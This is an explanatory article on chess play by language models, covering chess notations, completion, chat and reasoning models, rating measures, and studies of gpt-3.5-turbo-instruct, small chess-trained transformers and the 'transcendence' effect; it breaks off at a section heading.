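# Chess play by reasoning-trained language models compared with completion models

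## Chess as text: the three kinds of model and the measures of play

Language models play chess by writing moves. A large language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chess players have long recorded their games in a compact notation, so such a program can produce the moves of a game. Chess engines instead calculate variations on an internal board, and they have outplayed the best humans for decades. Developers did not design general-purpose language models for chess, and the models' chess ability comes mostly from the games and chess writing that happened to be in their training text.

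Interest in language models as chess players grew sharply in September 2023, when OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and people online discovered within days that it played respectably. That model plays by continuing the written record of a game. Since late 2024 developers have also released reasoning models, which write out an analysis of the position before they name a move. The two kinds make different sorts of mistakes. They may also be doing different things, since a model that continues game records could simply be imitating the players in those records, while one that analyses the position could be looking for the winning move.

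### One position in three notations

The usual text format for a whole game is PGN, short for Portable Game Notation. It comes from rec.games.chess' *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994), a standard that readers of that Internet newsgroup wrote so that people and programs could exchange games as plain text. A record opens with a header of bracketed tags, seven of them compulsory in archives, and the moves follow. This one has reached Black's second turn:

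```
[Event "Casual Game"]
[Site "?"]
[Date "????.??.??"]
[Round "?"]
[White "?"]
[Black "?"]
[Result "*"]
[BlackElo "1750"]
[WhiteElo "1800"]

1. e4 c5 2. Nf3 *
```

Each square has a letter for its column, a to h, and a number for its row, 1 to 8 counted from White's side. White has moved a pawn to e4, Black a pawn to c5, and White a knight to f3 (written N because K stands for the king). The question marks stand for unknown details, the two Elo tags give the players' ratings, and the asterisk marks an unfinished game. Without the final asterisk, the text is a continuation prompt, an unfinished record to which a language model adds the next move. The prompt includes the header, so names and ratings can affect what the model writes.

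FEN, or Forsyth-Edwards Notation, describes a single position on one line and leaves out how the players got there. The same position reads:

```
rnbqkbnr/pp1ppppp/8/2p5/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2
```

The first field lists the board row by row from the eighth rank down, with capital letters for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. Here "2p5" means two empty squares, a black pawn on c5 and five more empty squares. The next three fields give the side to move (b for Black), the remaining castling rights and the en passant square, which is a dash here because the last move was not a two-square pawn advance. The last two fields give the number of half-moves since a pawn move or capture, here one, and the number of the current full move.

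White could have reached the same arrangement of pieces by 1. Nf3 c5 2. e4. The game record would look quite different, while the FEN would change only in the en passant field and the half-move count. This hardly affects an engine, but a program that works only from the text would receive a different input for each game record.

A move can also be written in more than one way. PGN uses standard algebraic notation, which gives the piece and its destination, as in Nf3. Engines mostly communicate through UCI, the universal chess interface, designed by Rudolf Huber and Stefan Meyer-Kahlen. Meyer-Kahlen's *UCI (=universal chess interface)* defines a move as its starting square followed by its destination, so Nf3 becomes g1f3. Kingside castling for White is e1g1, and a pawn's promotion to a queen is written e7e8q.

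Standard notation is shorter than UCI, but writing it correctly takes more knowledge of the board. In an example from the rec.games.chess guide, White has knights on c3 and g1, and both attack the empty square e2. Moving the g1 knight there is written "Nge2" to show which knight moved. But if White's king is on e1, a black bishop is on b4 and d2 is empty, the bishop pins the c3 knight to the king. Only the g1 knight can then legally move to e2, so the correct notation is "Ne2", and a writer who has lost track of the bishop gets it wrong. UCI avoids the problem because the move is written "g1e2" in both cases, but game archives use standard notation, and UCI moves are presumably much rarer in the text from which language models learn.

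### Completion, chat and reasoning models

All three kinds of model rest on next-token prediction. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and a move such as Nf3 may take two or three of them. Given a text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the program that runs it picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. If the tokens happened to be N, f and 3, the probability of the whole move would be a product:

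P(Nf3 | record) = P(N | record) × P(f | record, N) × P(3 | record, N, f)

Developers train the model on real text by adjusting its parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This training doesn't use the rules of chess or reward winning. To get a move from the model, Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, gives it the record of the moves so far and asks it to predict what comes next. When he gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct a header and the single move 1. e4, it wrote e5, the most conventional reply.

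A model with only this training is a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, depending on what usually comes after such text. In instruction tuning, developers train the base model further on instructions paired with good responses, and commonly also on human judgements about which of two responses is better, until it reliably does what the text asks. A chat model is tuned in this way to answer in a conversation. It receives the user's words in a fixed format of alternating turns and replies as the assistant, but it has not learned to write out long working first.

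"Completion model" describes a way of using a model as much as a way of training it. The model is given a text without a chat format and continues it. The main example in chess, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, is a completion model but not a pure base model. As Carlini points out, OpenAI had tuned it to follow instructions, so a lack of tuning can't explain its chess play. OpenAI offered it as the replacement for older models of the same sort, and it kept the plain text interface, which allowed users to give it a bare game record.

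To make a reasoning model, developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model writes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations with known results or code with tests. Each attempt consists of working and a final answer. Attempts that end in a correct answer earn a reward, and the procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make similar working more probable. The resulting model writes at length before it answers, and this text is called its reasoning trace. Early examples include OpenAI's o1 and o3, and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

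A reasoning model, like a completion model, produces text one token at a time, but it writes a trace before giving its move. When a completion model writes Nf3 directly after the game record, it has to track the pieces and choose among them within the computation that produces those two or three tokens. A reasoning model can first write down where the pieces are, try a move, write the likely reply and reject the idea. Everything it writes becomes part of the text from which it produces the next token, so it can also write a false statement about the board and build on it.

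### Engines, errors and ratings

Researchers usually judge a move with a chess engine, a program that combines search with evaluation. The search uses a method called minimax. The engine tries each of its own moves and each possible reply, scores the resulting positions, and chooses the move that leaves it best off after the opponent's best reply. It then repeats the process one half-move deeper. The starting position has 20 legal moves, and later positions usually have more. With 30 moves available at each turn, eight half-moves produce about 656 billion lines, so engines discard most branches early. The developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, report that version 15.1 at great depth follows an average of only about 1.5 moves at each half-move.

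A sample session in Meyer-Kahlen's specification shows how an engine's choice of move changes as it searches. After 1. e4 e5, the engine ranks the bishop move f1b5 best when it has examined 13 positions, and f1c4 best by 255. When the user stops the search, it returns the knight move g1f3. Language models, by contrast, have no explicit search through the tree of moves built into their design, as Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) note in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey that maps 84 groups of chess studies.

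The engine evaluates positions in centipawns. Traditionally, +100 means an advantage worth one pawn. If the best move in a position keeps an evaluation of +50 and the player chooses one that leads to −250, the move loses 300 centipawns. The average of these losses over a game is a common measure of move quality. In newer versions of Stockfish, however, an advantage of 1.0 pawn no longer represents material on the board. It means a 50% chance of winning, according to a model the developers fitted to games the engine played against itself. Average losses from two studies are comparable only if the studies used similar engines, versions and search depths.

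A blunder is a legal move that makes the player's evaluation much worse. Stockfish does not label blunders, but websites and other programs do so based on its output. Anyone who counts blunders has to choose how large a drop qualifies, and that threshold is a matter of convention.

Illegal moves are a separate kind of failure that matters a great deal for language models but hardly at all for engines. The text "Nf3" is well formed in every game, but its legality depends on where the knights stand, whether one of them shields the king from attack, and whether the king is already in check. Castling also depends on whether the king or the rook has moved earlier in the game. The standard from rec.games.chess allows illegal moves only in a record's comments, so the records a model learns from contain almost none. This favours legal play as long as the text resembles an ordinary record, but the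 model has to infer the rules from moves that people played, without any examples marked as illegal.

The same model can get different results under different harnesses because they handle illegal moves differently. A harness is the program that shows the model the position, reads its move and passes it on. Carlini wrote a small one in Python to connect gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to the chess site Lichess. One harness may end the game at the first illegal move, another may ask again several times, and a third may list the legal moves in the prompt, which makes illegal moves rare.

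Playing strength, finally, is a matter of results against opponents, and the usual scale for it is the Elo rating. A win counts one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. A player with rating R who meets an opponent with rating R_opp has the expected score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opp − R)/400))

If the two players have equal ratings, the exponent is 0 and E is 0.5. If a player is rated 400 points below the opponent, the exponent is 1 and E is 1/11, or about 0.09 points a game. Over 100 games, that could mean 9 wins and 91 losses or 18 draws and 82 losses, since the formula does not distinguish between these results.

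The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so a rating is meaningless until someone fixes the rating of at least one player in the group. For this reason, Stockfish's developers warn against comparing ratings from different pools of opponents. An 1800 on a chess website, an 1800 from FIDE, the international chess federation, and an 1800 that a researcher calculates from games against engines are three different measurements. Draws also shrink rating differences. The developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, a convincing victory that the formula converts to a difference of only about 60 points.

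A player can do well on one of legality, move quality and strength and badly on another. A player who makes excellent moves for 30 turns and then an illegal one may lose the game under a strict harness, and one who plays only legal moves may still lose every piece. Ciancarini and Pareschi classify the three separately and add human-likeness, which is how closely a program's choices match those of people at a given level. In imitative play, a model chooses what the players in its training data would probably have chosen, so it could do well on human-likeness by repeating a typical human mistake. They also do not treat good moves alone as evidence that a system looks ahead or plans, a caution that applies to both completion models and reasoning models.

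### An older model ahead of newer ones

By September 2023, OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-4, a chat model larger and more capable than any in the GPT-3.5 family, for half a year. Carlini, a casual chess player, found that GPT-4 could not get through a full game against him without a few illegal moves, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct beat him. One amateur's experience is thin evidence, but in a 2024 comparison of models against Stockfish, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct also did better than newer chat models. An early small reasoning model, o1-mini, lost along with the chat models, although all of these models were better than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at most other tasks.

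## How completion models play: continuing a game record

### One move, step by step

The record shown earlier stops after 1. e4 c5 2. Nf3, so a completion model that receives it, header and moves together, should continue with a move by Black. Suppose, for simplicity, that each candidate move is a single token, and that the model gives 50% to the pawn move d6, 30% to the knight move Nc6, 15% to e6 and 5% to f6, which only weakens Black's position. (These figures are invented.)

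The program that runs the model now draws one token at random, but it first adjusts the probabilities with a setting called temperature. If p_i is the model's probability for token i and τ is the temperature, the program draws token i with probability

q_i = p_i^(1/τ) / Σ_j p_j^(1/τ)

At τ = 1 the probabilities are unchanged, and the program plays the poor move f6 about once in twenty tries. At τ = 0.5 the four moves get about 68%, 25%, 6% and 1%. As τ approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%, and the program picks d6 every time. Temperature only determines how often the program plays something other than the most probable move, and adds no chess knowledge.

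After d6, the model would go on to write White's next move as well, since a record does not end after one move. Acher (2023), in *Debunking the Chessboard*, therefore cut off each output after five or six tokens, enough for a long move such as exd8=Q. The harness reads the first move in the output, checks it on a board that an ordinary chess program maintains, and adds it to the record if it is legal. It then adds the opponent's move and sends the whole record again. The model carries no board over from one turn to the next, and as Carlini points out, it has to process the entire game from the first move each time.

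Small formatting details can spoil this procedure. In one of Carlini's test games, a colleague castled kingside, written O-O in PGN. The model continued with "-O", which turned the colleague's move into O-O-O, castling queenside. Both moves were legal and the harness had left no space after the text, so the model completed the opponent's move instead of making its own. Carlini fixed this by adding a space in that one case.

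### The first results, September 2023

Grant Slatton (2023) drew attention to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in a Twitter post on 18 September 2023. He had earlier tried to build a chess bot on GPT-4 by describing the board and asking for step-by-step reasoning, but it lost badly even to an engine that looked one half-move ahead. He prompted gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with only a header in the style of a grandmaster game, followed by the moves. The model beat Stockfish level 4 on Lichess, which he rated at 1700, and lost to level 5, which he rated at 2000. He concluded that it played at about 1800.

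Slatton entered Stockfish's moves by hand, so his sample was small. Another user then automated the procedure and had the model play 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4. That user also estimated the model's rating at about 1800, and found that 99.7% of its 8,000 moves were legal. Carlini's Lichess bot had played at least a few thousand moves without an illegal one when he wrote about it.

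Acher ran the most careful of these early tests. On a budget of $100, he collected 573 games by gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, 439 of them from the normal starting position against Stockfish 16 at several skill levels, with estimated ratings from 1300 to 2000. The model scored 32%, counting illegal moves as losses. Acher estimated its rating with FIDE's method, which adjusts the opponents' average rating up or down according to the score. This gave 1696 for all games, 1743 for games without illegal moves, and 1742 for all games at temperature 0. His overall estimate was 1750, plus or minus 50.

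The margin of 50 is Acher's judgement, not a statistical interval. He warns that the ratings of the weakened Stockfish levels are estimates, calibrated for a particular version and settings. The three independent figures of 1700 to 1800 agree fairly well, but all depend on Stockfish's levels, so they could share an error. Acher estimates that a FIDE rating of 1750 would put a player in about the top 15% of blitz players on Lichess.

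Illegal moves ended 70 of Acher's 439 games, or 16%. Only 0.3% of the model's moves against Stockfish were illegal, which matches the 99.7% legality rate. But games averaged 50 moves, and an error rate of 0.3% a move gives about a 14% chance of at least one error in a game of that length.

Most of these failures have little to do with the rules of chess:

| What the model wrote | Games |
|---|---|
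| "1-0" or the start of it, the mark for a White win | 53 |
| A promotion without the new piece, such as "gxh8=" | 6 |
| The start of a comment, such as a clock time | 5 |
| A move that the pieces could not make | 6 |

The model played Black in all but one of the games that stopped with a result, so it was recording its own loss. Acher checked 48 of the final positions with Stockfish. Of these, 19 were forced mates for White, 25 were clearly better for White, and 4 were unclear. Stopping there can be read as resignation, but it is also what continuing a game record would look like, since many human games end when the loser resigns, and the result comes next in the file. Acher's header had also given the result as "1-0" from the start.

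Excluding failures caused by results, comments and unfinished promotions, 1.4% of the games contained an illegal move. Typically the model moved a pinned piece or moved a piece through another one. A harness can be designed to repair those other failures, but Acher chose not to because he wasn't sure he would still be testing the model if he did.

A completion interface does not guarantee this level of play. Acher also tested text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI completion model, and it wrote an illegal move in 72 of 73 games, which lasted 12 moves on average. Training data may account for part of the difference, but outsiders don't know which games gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from. *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-4's pretraining included only games by players rated 1800 or higher. If OpenAI selected the games for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct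 in a similar way, the model played slightly below the weakest players it had learned from, as far as ratings from different pools can be compared.

### Which player the model continues

A record in the training data could come from a world championship or from two beginners, and the best prediction of the next move differs between them. One can write a good prediction as a sum over levels of skill s:

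P(move | record) = Σ_s P(s | record) × P(move | position, s)

The first factor is the probability, given the record so far, that a player of level s is to move. The second is how often players of that level choose the move in this position. A neural network may not compute this sum explicitly, but its output should be close to it if the network predicts well.

After 1. e4 e5 2. Bc4 Nc6 3. Qh5, White threatens checkmate on f7. The pawn move g6 stops the threat, while the knight move Nf6 attacks the queen but allows mate on the next move. Suppose beginners play Nf6 in 40% of such games and strong players never do. If the record leaves the two groups equally likely, the model should give Nf6 a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. If a header with two ratings above 2800 reduces the beginners' share to 5%, the probability falls to 2%. The header would thus improve the model's play without changing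 its ability to analyze the position.

The evidence that headers do this to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is mixed. Carlini's header named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, with ratings of 2900 and 2800. He supposed that this mattered little but did not test it. Acher tested it by replacing a header with Carlsen at 2885 and Ian Nepomniachtchi at 2812 with one that had made-up grandmasters at 2737 and 2612. The model's rating at temperature 0 hardly moved, from 1742 to 1752, and Acher concluded that no header had a special effect. But both headers describe elite players, so the comparison could not show what a header with two beginners would do. In a later note in his code repository, Acher reports that the wording of the prompt had a significant effect in one well-chosen position, the Qh5 position above, where it shifted the model's choice between g6 and Nf6.

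The moves also give the model information about who is playing. Carlini gave the model a record in which White had played the Bongcloud, a joke opening that brings the king out on the second move (1. e4 e5 2. Ke2). A player who wants to win would develop the pieces, but the model replied with 2... Ke7, bringing out its own king, which is one of the worst replies available. Carlini's explanation is that people who play the Bongcloud are usually not playing a serious game, and their opponents tend to join in. Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura once played these same moves against each other.

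Carlini then tested the effect of the record more systematically with tactical puzzles from Lichess. The puzzle database gives only the position in FEN, and the model plays well only from a full record, so he traced several thousand puzzles back to the games they came from. For each position, he also used a program to construct a different legal sequence of moves that led to it. These sequences were absurd, with queens given away for nothing. The model solved about half as many puzzles after the constructed records as after the real ones.

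Carlini suggested that the model might treat the absurd record as a game between weak players and continue it with weak moves, or that it might lose track of where the pieces are. His experiment can't distinguish these explanations because both would produce bad moves. Researchers would have to examine the model's internals to tell them apart, but OpenAI has never released the parameters of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

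### The board and the players inside a small model

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two models with the same general design as the GPT models but a tiny fraction of their size. One had 25 million parameters in 8 layers, and the other had 50 million in 16 layers. He trained them only to predict the next character in the text of 16 million Lichess games, without giving them the rules, a board or ratings.

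The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against Stockfish 16 at level 0, which Karvonen estimates is rated about 1300 Elo. By the tenth turn, none of 100 sampled games still matched a game in the training data, so the model was not replaying memorised games.

Karvonen used linear probes to test whether the model tracks the board. As the model processes a text, each layer produces a list of 512 numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds them up. For each of the 64 squares, he trained a probe to classify the square as empty or as holding one of the twelve kinds of piece. A square's contents are not a simple weighted sum of the characters in the game record, so a linear probe can identify them only if the network has already done most of the necessary computation.

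The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly on games that neither the model nor the probes had seen, an error rate of about one square in every four positions. The same probes on a network with random parameters got 74.7%, a score achievable largely by knowing where pieces usually stand.

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so Karvonen also edited the activations. He chose a piece the model was about to move and subtracted the direction the probe associated with that piece on that square, leaving the text of the record unchanged. If the model picks its moves from this internal board, it should now play as if the piece were gone. After the edit, 92% of its moves were legal on the board without the piece, compared with about 41% for the unedited model, which often moved that piece. The method was somewhat crude, and in one example the edit also blurred the positions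 of other pawns.

Karvonen found that the activations also contain information about the players' skill. A probe could tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a random network, though these two groups are easy to tell apart. When he had a probe predict the rating itself, the average error was 150 points. The error was only 215 points with a random network, because most players in the data had similar ratings.

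He then computed a "skill vector". He averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, did the same for 2,000 games by weak players, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations should make the model play like a stronger player, and subtracting it should do the opposite. He tested this over 5,000 games per setting against Stockfish level 0, both from the normal starting position and after 20 random moves. The larger model scored as follows:

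| Start of the game | Unedited | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The unedited score is higher than the 64% above because Karvonen limited Stockfish's search differently. The vector adds little when games start from the normal position. The average player in the training games was rated 1690, above the model's strength, so the model was presumably already playing about as well as it could. The model's score falls sharply when games start after random moves, and the vector restores a good part of it, raising it to 2.6 times the unedited score.

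When Karvonen applied the skill probe to 4,000 games with random openings, it classified 99.4% of them as games by weak players. The model apparently could still play better but didn't, because the record looked like the work of beginners. Carlini's first explanation for the puzzles is therefore at least partly right for this small model. It is probably incomplete, since 43.2% is still far below 69.6%. Random openings often give one side a big advantage, but if both sides benefit equally often, this should pull scores towards 50%, not below it. Errors in the model's tracking of the board may account for the rest of the gap.

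*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with an experiment on Maia-2, a network trained to predict the moves of human players at a given rating. Maia-2 reads the board directly and receives the rating as a separate input, so researchers can change the rating without changing anything else. The experiment used positions in which the model blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy hardly varied with the rating, so the threat was still represented in the activations when the model played a move that ignored it.

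Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns the activations into a move. In the lowest rating band, below 1200, the model's share of best moves rose from 14% to 83%. The figure is high partly because they chose positions that the model could already solve at its highest setting and trained a separate last layer for each concept. Maia-2 is not a language model, but the result shows in a cleaner setting that a network can imitate a weak player while retaining what it needs to play better.

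### Playing better than the players in the records

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model trained to imitate chess players can play better than the players in its training data when its moves are sampled at low temperature.

Their argument starts from an average. Suppose that k players contribute equally to the data and that player i chooses move y in position x with probability f_i(y | x). A model that fits the data perfectly learns

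f̄(y | x) = (1/k) × Σ_i f_i(y | x)

At temperature 1, a model that perfectly imitates a group of players chooses each move like a player drawn at random from the group. Its expected result in any set of positions is the average of the players' expected results, so at this temperature it can't exceed the best player's.

Now take three players and three positions, each with one good move and one blunder. Every player blunders in a different position:

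| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | blunder | good | good |
| Player B | good | blunder | good |
| Player C | good | good | blunder |

If three players face the same three positions and each blunders in a different one, each plays two good moves out of three. A model trained on their moves learns a probability of 2/3 for the good move and 1/3 for the blunder in every position. At temperature 1 it also averages two good moves. At temperature 0.5 the good move's probability rises to (2/3)² / ((2/3)² + (1/3)²) = 0.8, for an average of 2.4 good moves. As the temperature approaches 0, the model always plays the move most of the players chose, so it plays all three good moves, which none of the players did.

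The argument fails if the players make the same mistakes. If A and B both make the same blunder in Position 1, the model gives that blunder a probability of 2/3, and a low temperature makes it almost certain. At least one player also has to find the good move, because voting can't produce a move that nobody would play.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with three 50-million-parameter models trained on Lichess games in PGN, again without ratings. The training games came only from players rated up to 1000 for the first model, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. Each model played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The team had first calibrated these levels on Lichess against bots that imitate human players, so the models' ratings are roughly comparable with those of the players in the data.

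At a temperature close to 0, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of around 1500, which is hundreds of points above any player the 1000 model had learned from. At higher temperatures this advantage disappeared, as the theory predicts. The 1500 model did not surpass its training players at any temperature.

The improvement seems to come from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games by the 1000 model and, in each position, compared its move at temperature 0.001 with those it would have made at temperature 1. The lower temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably for a while and then blunder, each at a different moment.

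The paper suggests that the 1500 model failed because stronger players differ less from one another. In positions that occurred often enough to measure, moves were less varied as the rating limit rose. Most middlegame positions occur only once, so the measurement covers mainly openings and endgames. The explanation is plausible, but the paper did not test it directly, for instance by training on a more varied group of players with the same limit. The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that every player could have moved in every position. In real games, the model has to generalise from similar positions to ones that no one has played.

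Acher's results for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct are consistent with this. When he raised the temperature from 0 to 0.8, the model's rating across all games dropped from 1742 to 1519. In the invented example at the beginning, the bad move f6 has a 3% chance of being played at a temperature of 0.8. If each of 40 moves has a 3% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad move is about 70%. Acher's results do not show that the model outplayed the people it learned from, since nobody outside OpenAI knows their ratings.

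Later work has refined the result and suggests a limit to it. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call the voting effect "skill denoising" and confirm that it requires uncorrelated errors. They distinguish it from two other ways an imitator could surpass its sources: combining experts who are each good in their own area, and putting pieces of knowledge together in ways no expert did. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a 210-million-parameter model on 1.07 billion Lichess games between players rated at least 1800. The model always plays the legal move it rates most probable, the setting that should benefit most from voting. It reached a rating of 1837 against a weakened Stockfish. Further training on games by players rated 2200 or more raised this to 1890.

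Badanin cautions that the engine's scale is neither a Lichess nor a FIDE rating, so the model's strength can't be compared exactly with that of its players. But much stronger examples improved its play only slightly. Perhaps strong players' moves depend on calculation that a model can't easily copy from the moves alone. If so, voting would not help much with their games, because the players' errors would no longer be the main limit on the model's play.

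### Format, unusual positions and hard moves

Completion models play well only if the text looks like a normal game record. Acher tried telling gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in words that it was playing chess, but this worked less well than giving it only a header and moves. Carlini could not use a FEN position without the game that led to it. The conversation format adds another difficulty for chat models.

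In unusual positions, playing strength falls more than the rate of legal moves. Acher had gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct play 73 games that started with ten random moves, and it made an illegal move in only two. He could not estimate its rating in these games because the random moves usually left one side with a winning position. Against an opponent that moved at random, which also produces unusual positions, it won 44 of the 45 games it completed legally and drew the other by repetition. Another 16 games ended when it wrote an unfinished promotion or a comment. So it did not need familiar openings to keep track of the pieces. The declines that Carlini and Karvonen measured were in the quality of the moves.

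The third weakness is that the model can't take longer over a difficult move. It performs the same fixed calculations for every token, whether the move is an obvious recapture or a sacrifice that works only because of something four moves later. In Karvonen's larger model, probes could not recover an accurate board state before layer 12 of 16. He supposes that the network works out possible moves alongside the board, then uses its estimate of the players' skill to choose among them in the last layers.

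Some of the gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct games show the effect. In a puzzle rated 2600 on Lichess, the model found a queen capture that looks losing but wins because the defending pawn cannot safely recapture. In another puzzle, it only had to push a pawn, but it moved a different one. Slatton noticed that after the model blundered against strong levels of Stockfish, it could often predict the reply that punished the blunder, though it had not taken that reply into account when choosing its own move. He thought that adding even a little search could raise the model's rating above 2000, but neither he nor Acher built this.

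A network can play above this level without search. Badanin cites a 270-million-parameter network that learned from Stockfish's evaluations of moves and reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 without searching. Its training data contained the results of an engine's calculation for each position, while a game record contains only the move that someone played. PGN does allow comments in braces, which annotators use to explain a move or give a better one. When gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct began such a comment in Acher's tests, the harness counted the comment as an illegal move.

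## Why chat models play worse than completion models

gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played at about 1750 in Acher's tests, but OpenAI's chat models, including the more capable GPT-4, struggled to finish a game. Slatton had earlier announced that GPT could not play chess, but on the first day he narrowed this claim to the chat models. OpenAI had tuned those models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the responses people prefer, and he thought the tuning had damaged a skill that the underlying models had. But chat models also receive text in a different form, and models from different developers learn from different data, so a completion model's win could be due to any of these differences.

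### Dynomight's experiment

In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight compared a wider range of models in *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*. *Rauno's Shortform* counts 13 models, each playing against Stockfish at its lowest difficulty. They ranged from a small open-weight Llama model to OpenAI's closed models, including the reasoning model o1-mini. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), every model got the same prompt, which told it to be a chess grandmaster, use standard notation and choose its next move. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct won consistently. The chat models and o1-mini lost.

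Illegal moves did not decide these games. For the open models, Dynomight listed the legal moves and restricted output to them with a grammar, a filter that allows only text matching a given pattern. OpenAI's interface did not fully support grammars, so OpenAI's models got up to ten tries per turn, after which the harness played a random legal move. If attempts are independent, a model whose attempts are illegal half the time would need a random move about once in a thousand turns, and one whose attempts are illegal 90% of the time would need one on 35% of turns. Random moves therefore mattered only for a model that hardly ever produced a legal move.

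The grammar may have hurt the open models more. Such filters usually work token by token. Suppose a model gives 40% to the illegal knight move Nd5, 2% to the legal but poor Na4, and 30% to the good bishop move Be2 (these figures are also invented). The first token is N with 42% or B with 30%, and the filter allows both because each can begin a legal move. The program picks N 58% of the time and must then finish with a4, so it plays Na4 that often even though the model gave the move only 2%. How often this happened in Dynomight's games is unknown.

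Rauno reports that Karvonen, who had earlier written a program to test language models at chess, found that many of GPT-4's losses to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct came from illegal moves. Dynomight's test forced models to play legal moves and the chat models still lost, so the moves they chose must have been worse too. A reader of the Hackaday article objected that forcing legal moves is not a fair test of playing strength. It doesn't measure who would win under strict rules, but it helps explain why chat models lose.

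Instruction tuning can't explain why gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct won, because the chat models had been through the same kind of tuning and it plays at least as well when the prompt contains no instruction. Hackaday had suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct won because OpenAI had tuned it to follow instructions and the prompt was an instruction.

### More chess in OpenAI's training data

Dynomight proposed four explanations, which Rauno lists. Large enough base models might learn chess and then lose that ability during instruction tuning. OpenAI might have trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games than other models. Some variants of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, might suit chess better than others. Or different kinds of training data might compete for room in the network, so a model with a smaller share of chess in its data would learn the game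 less well.

Open models can help test whether tuning destroys the skill, because several developers publish both a base model and its chat version. If tuning were the main cause, the base models should have done much better than their chat versions. Rauno expected a large gap but found that it was much smaller in other model families than in OpenAI's.

A commenter on Rauno's post pointed out a flaw in this comparison. Dynomight had given the base models an instruction, which is not how people normally test them. A base model might continue such a prompt as if it came from a forum post or a set of exercises, where the chess may be good or bad. The commenter suggested repeating the test with a completion prompt, which would also separate the effect of RLHF from that of the format. Until someone does, the open base models' poor results may mean either that they lack the skill or that the prompt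 failed to bring it out.

Better evidence that OpenAI's models had an unusual amount of good chess to learn from comes from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which studies how well a strong model learns from training labels supplied by a weaker one. Chess puzzles were one of the tasks. An appendix to the paper is the source of the minimum rating of 1800 that Willison quoted for the games in GPT-4's pretraining data. The experiments used pretrained-only models from the GPT-4 family with the same pretraining data. The appendix describes their performance without any puzzle training as a strong baseline, and gives the games in the pretraining data as a reason.

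Such a filter should improve a model's play, since it leaves fewer weak players to imitate. The training data also seems to have included a lot of chess. *OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess* estimates the amount for two other OpenAI completion models, babbage-002 and davinci-002 (which is not the text-davinci-003 that did so badly in Acher's tests). In training, a special marker separates one document from the next. When a prompt contains only this marker, the model generates a new document, and at temperature 1 each kind of document should appear about as often as it did in the training data. Chess games made up 4% of the samples from davinci-002 and 1% of those from babbage-002.

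These figures are shares of documents. Chess games are short, so they make up a smaller share of the tokens. If the average game were a quarter as long as the average document, 4% of the documents would contain about 1% of the tokens, which is still a lot for one board game. According to the post, OpenAI may also have added chess in a later round of tuning, in which case the pretraining data contained less of it.

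Willison linked the rating filter to the fact that, as of November 2024, no other company's model had been shown to play chess well. The link is plausible, although OpenAI's statement covers only GPT-4. Better data can explain the gap between OpenAI and other developers, but the gap between OpenAI's own chat and completion models must have another cause. GPT-4 was trained on the filtered games, and its chat version still played worse than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

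There is little evidence that architecture explains the gap. Karvonen's small models learned to play legally with the standard GPT design, so legal play doesn't require a special one. Some designs may still learn chess better than others, but testing that would require comparing several designs trained on the same text.

The effect of other text competing with chess for a model's parameters is harder to judge, because it is difficult to separate from the effect of the number of games. Karvonen's model was trained only on chess games, while a general model of any size must use the same parameters for law, cookery and code. Adding games to the training text raises both their number and their share. To separate the two effects, a developer would have to train several models on the same games with different amounts of other text, and Dynomight's comparison included no such models.

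### One block of moves or a series of messages

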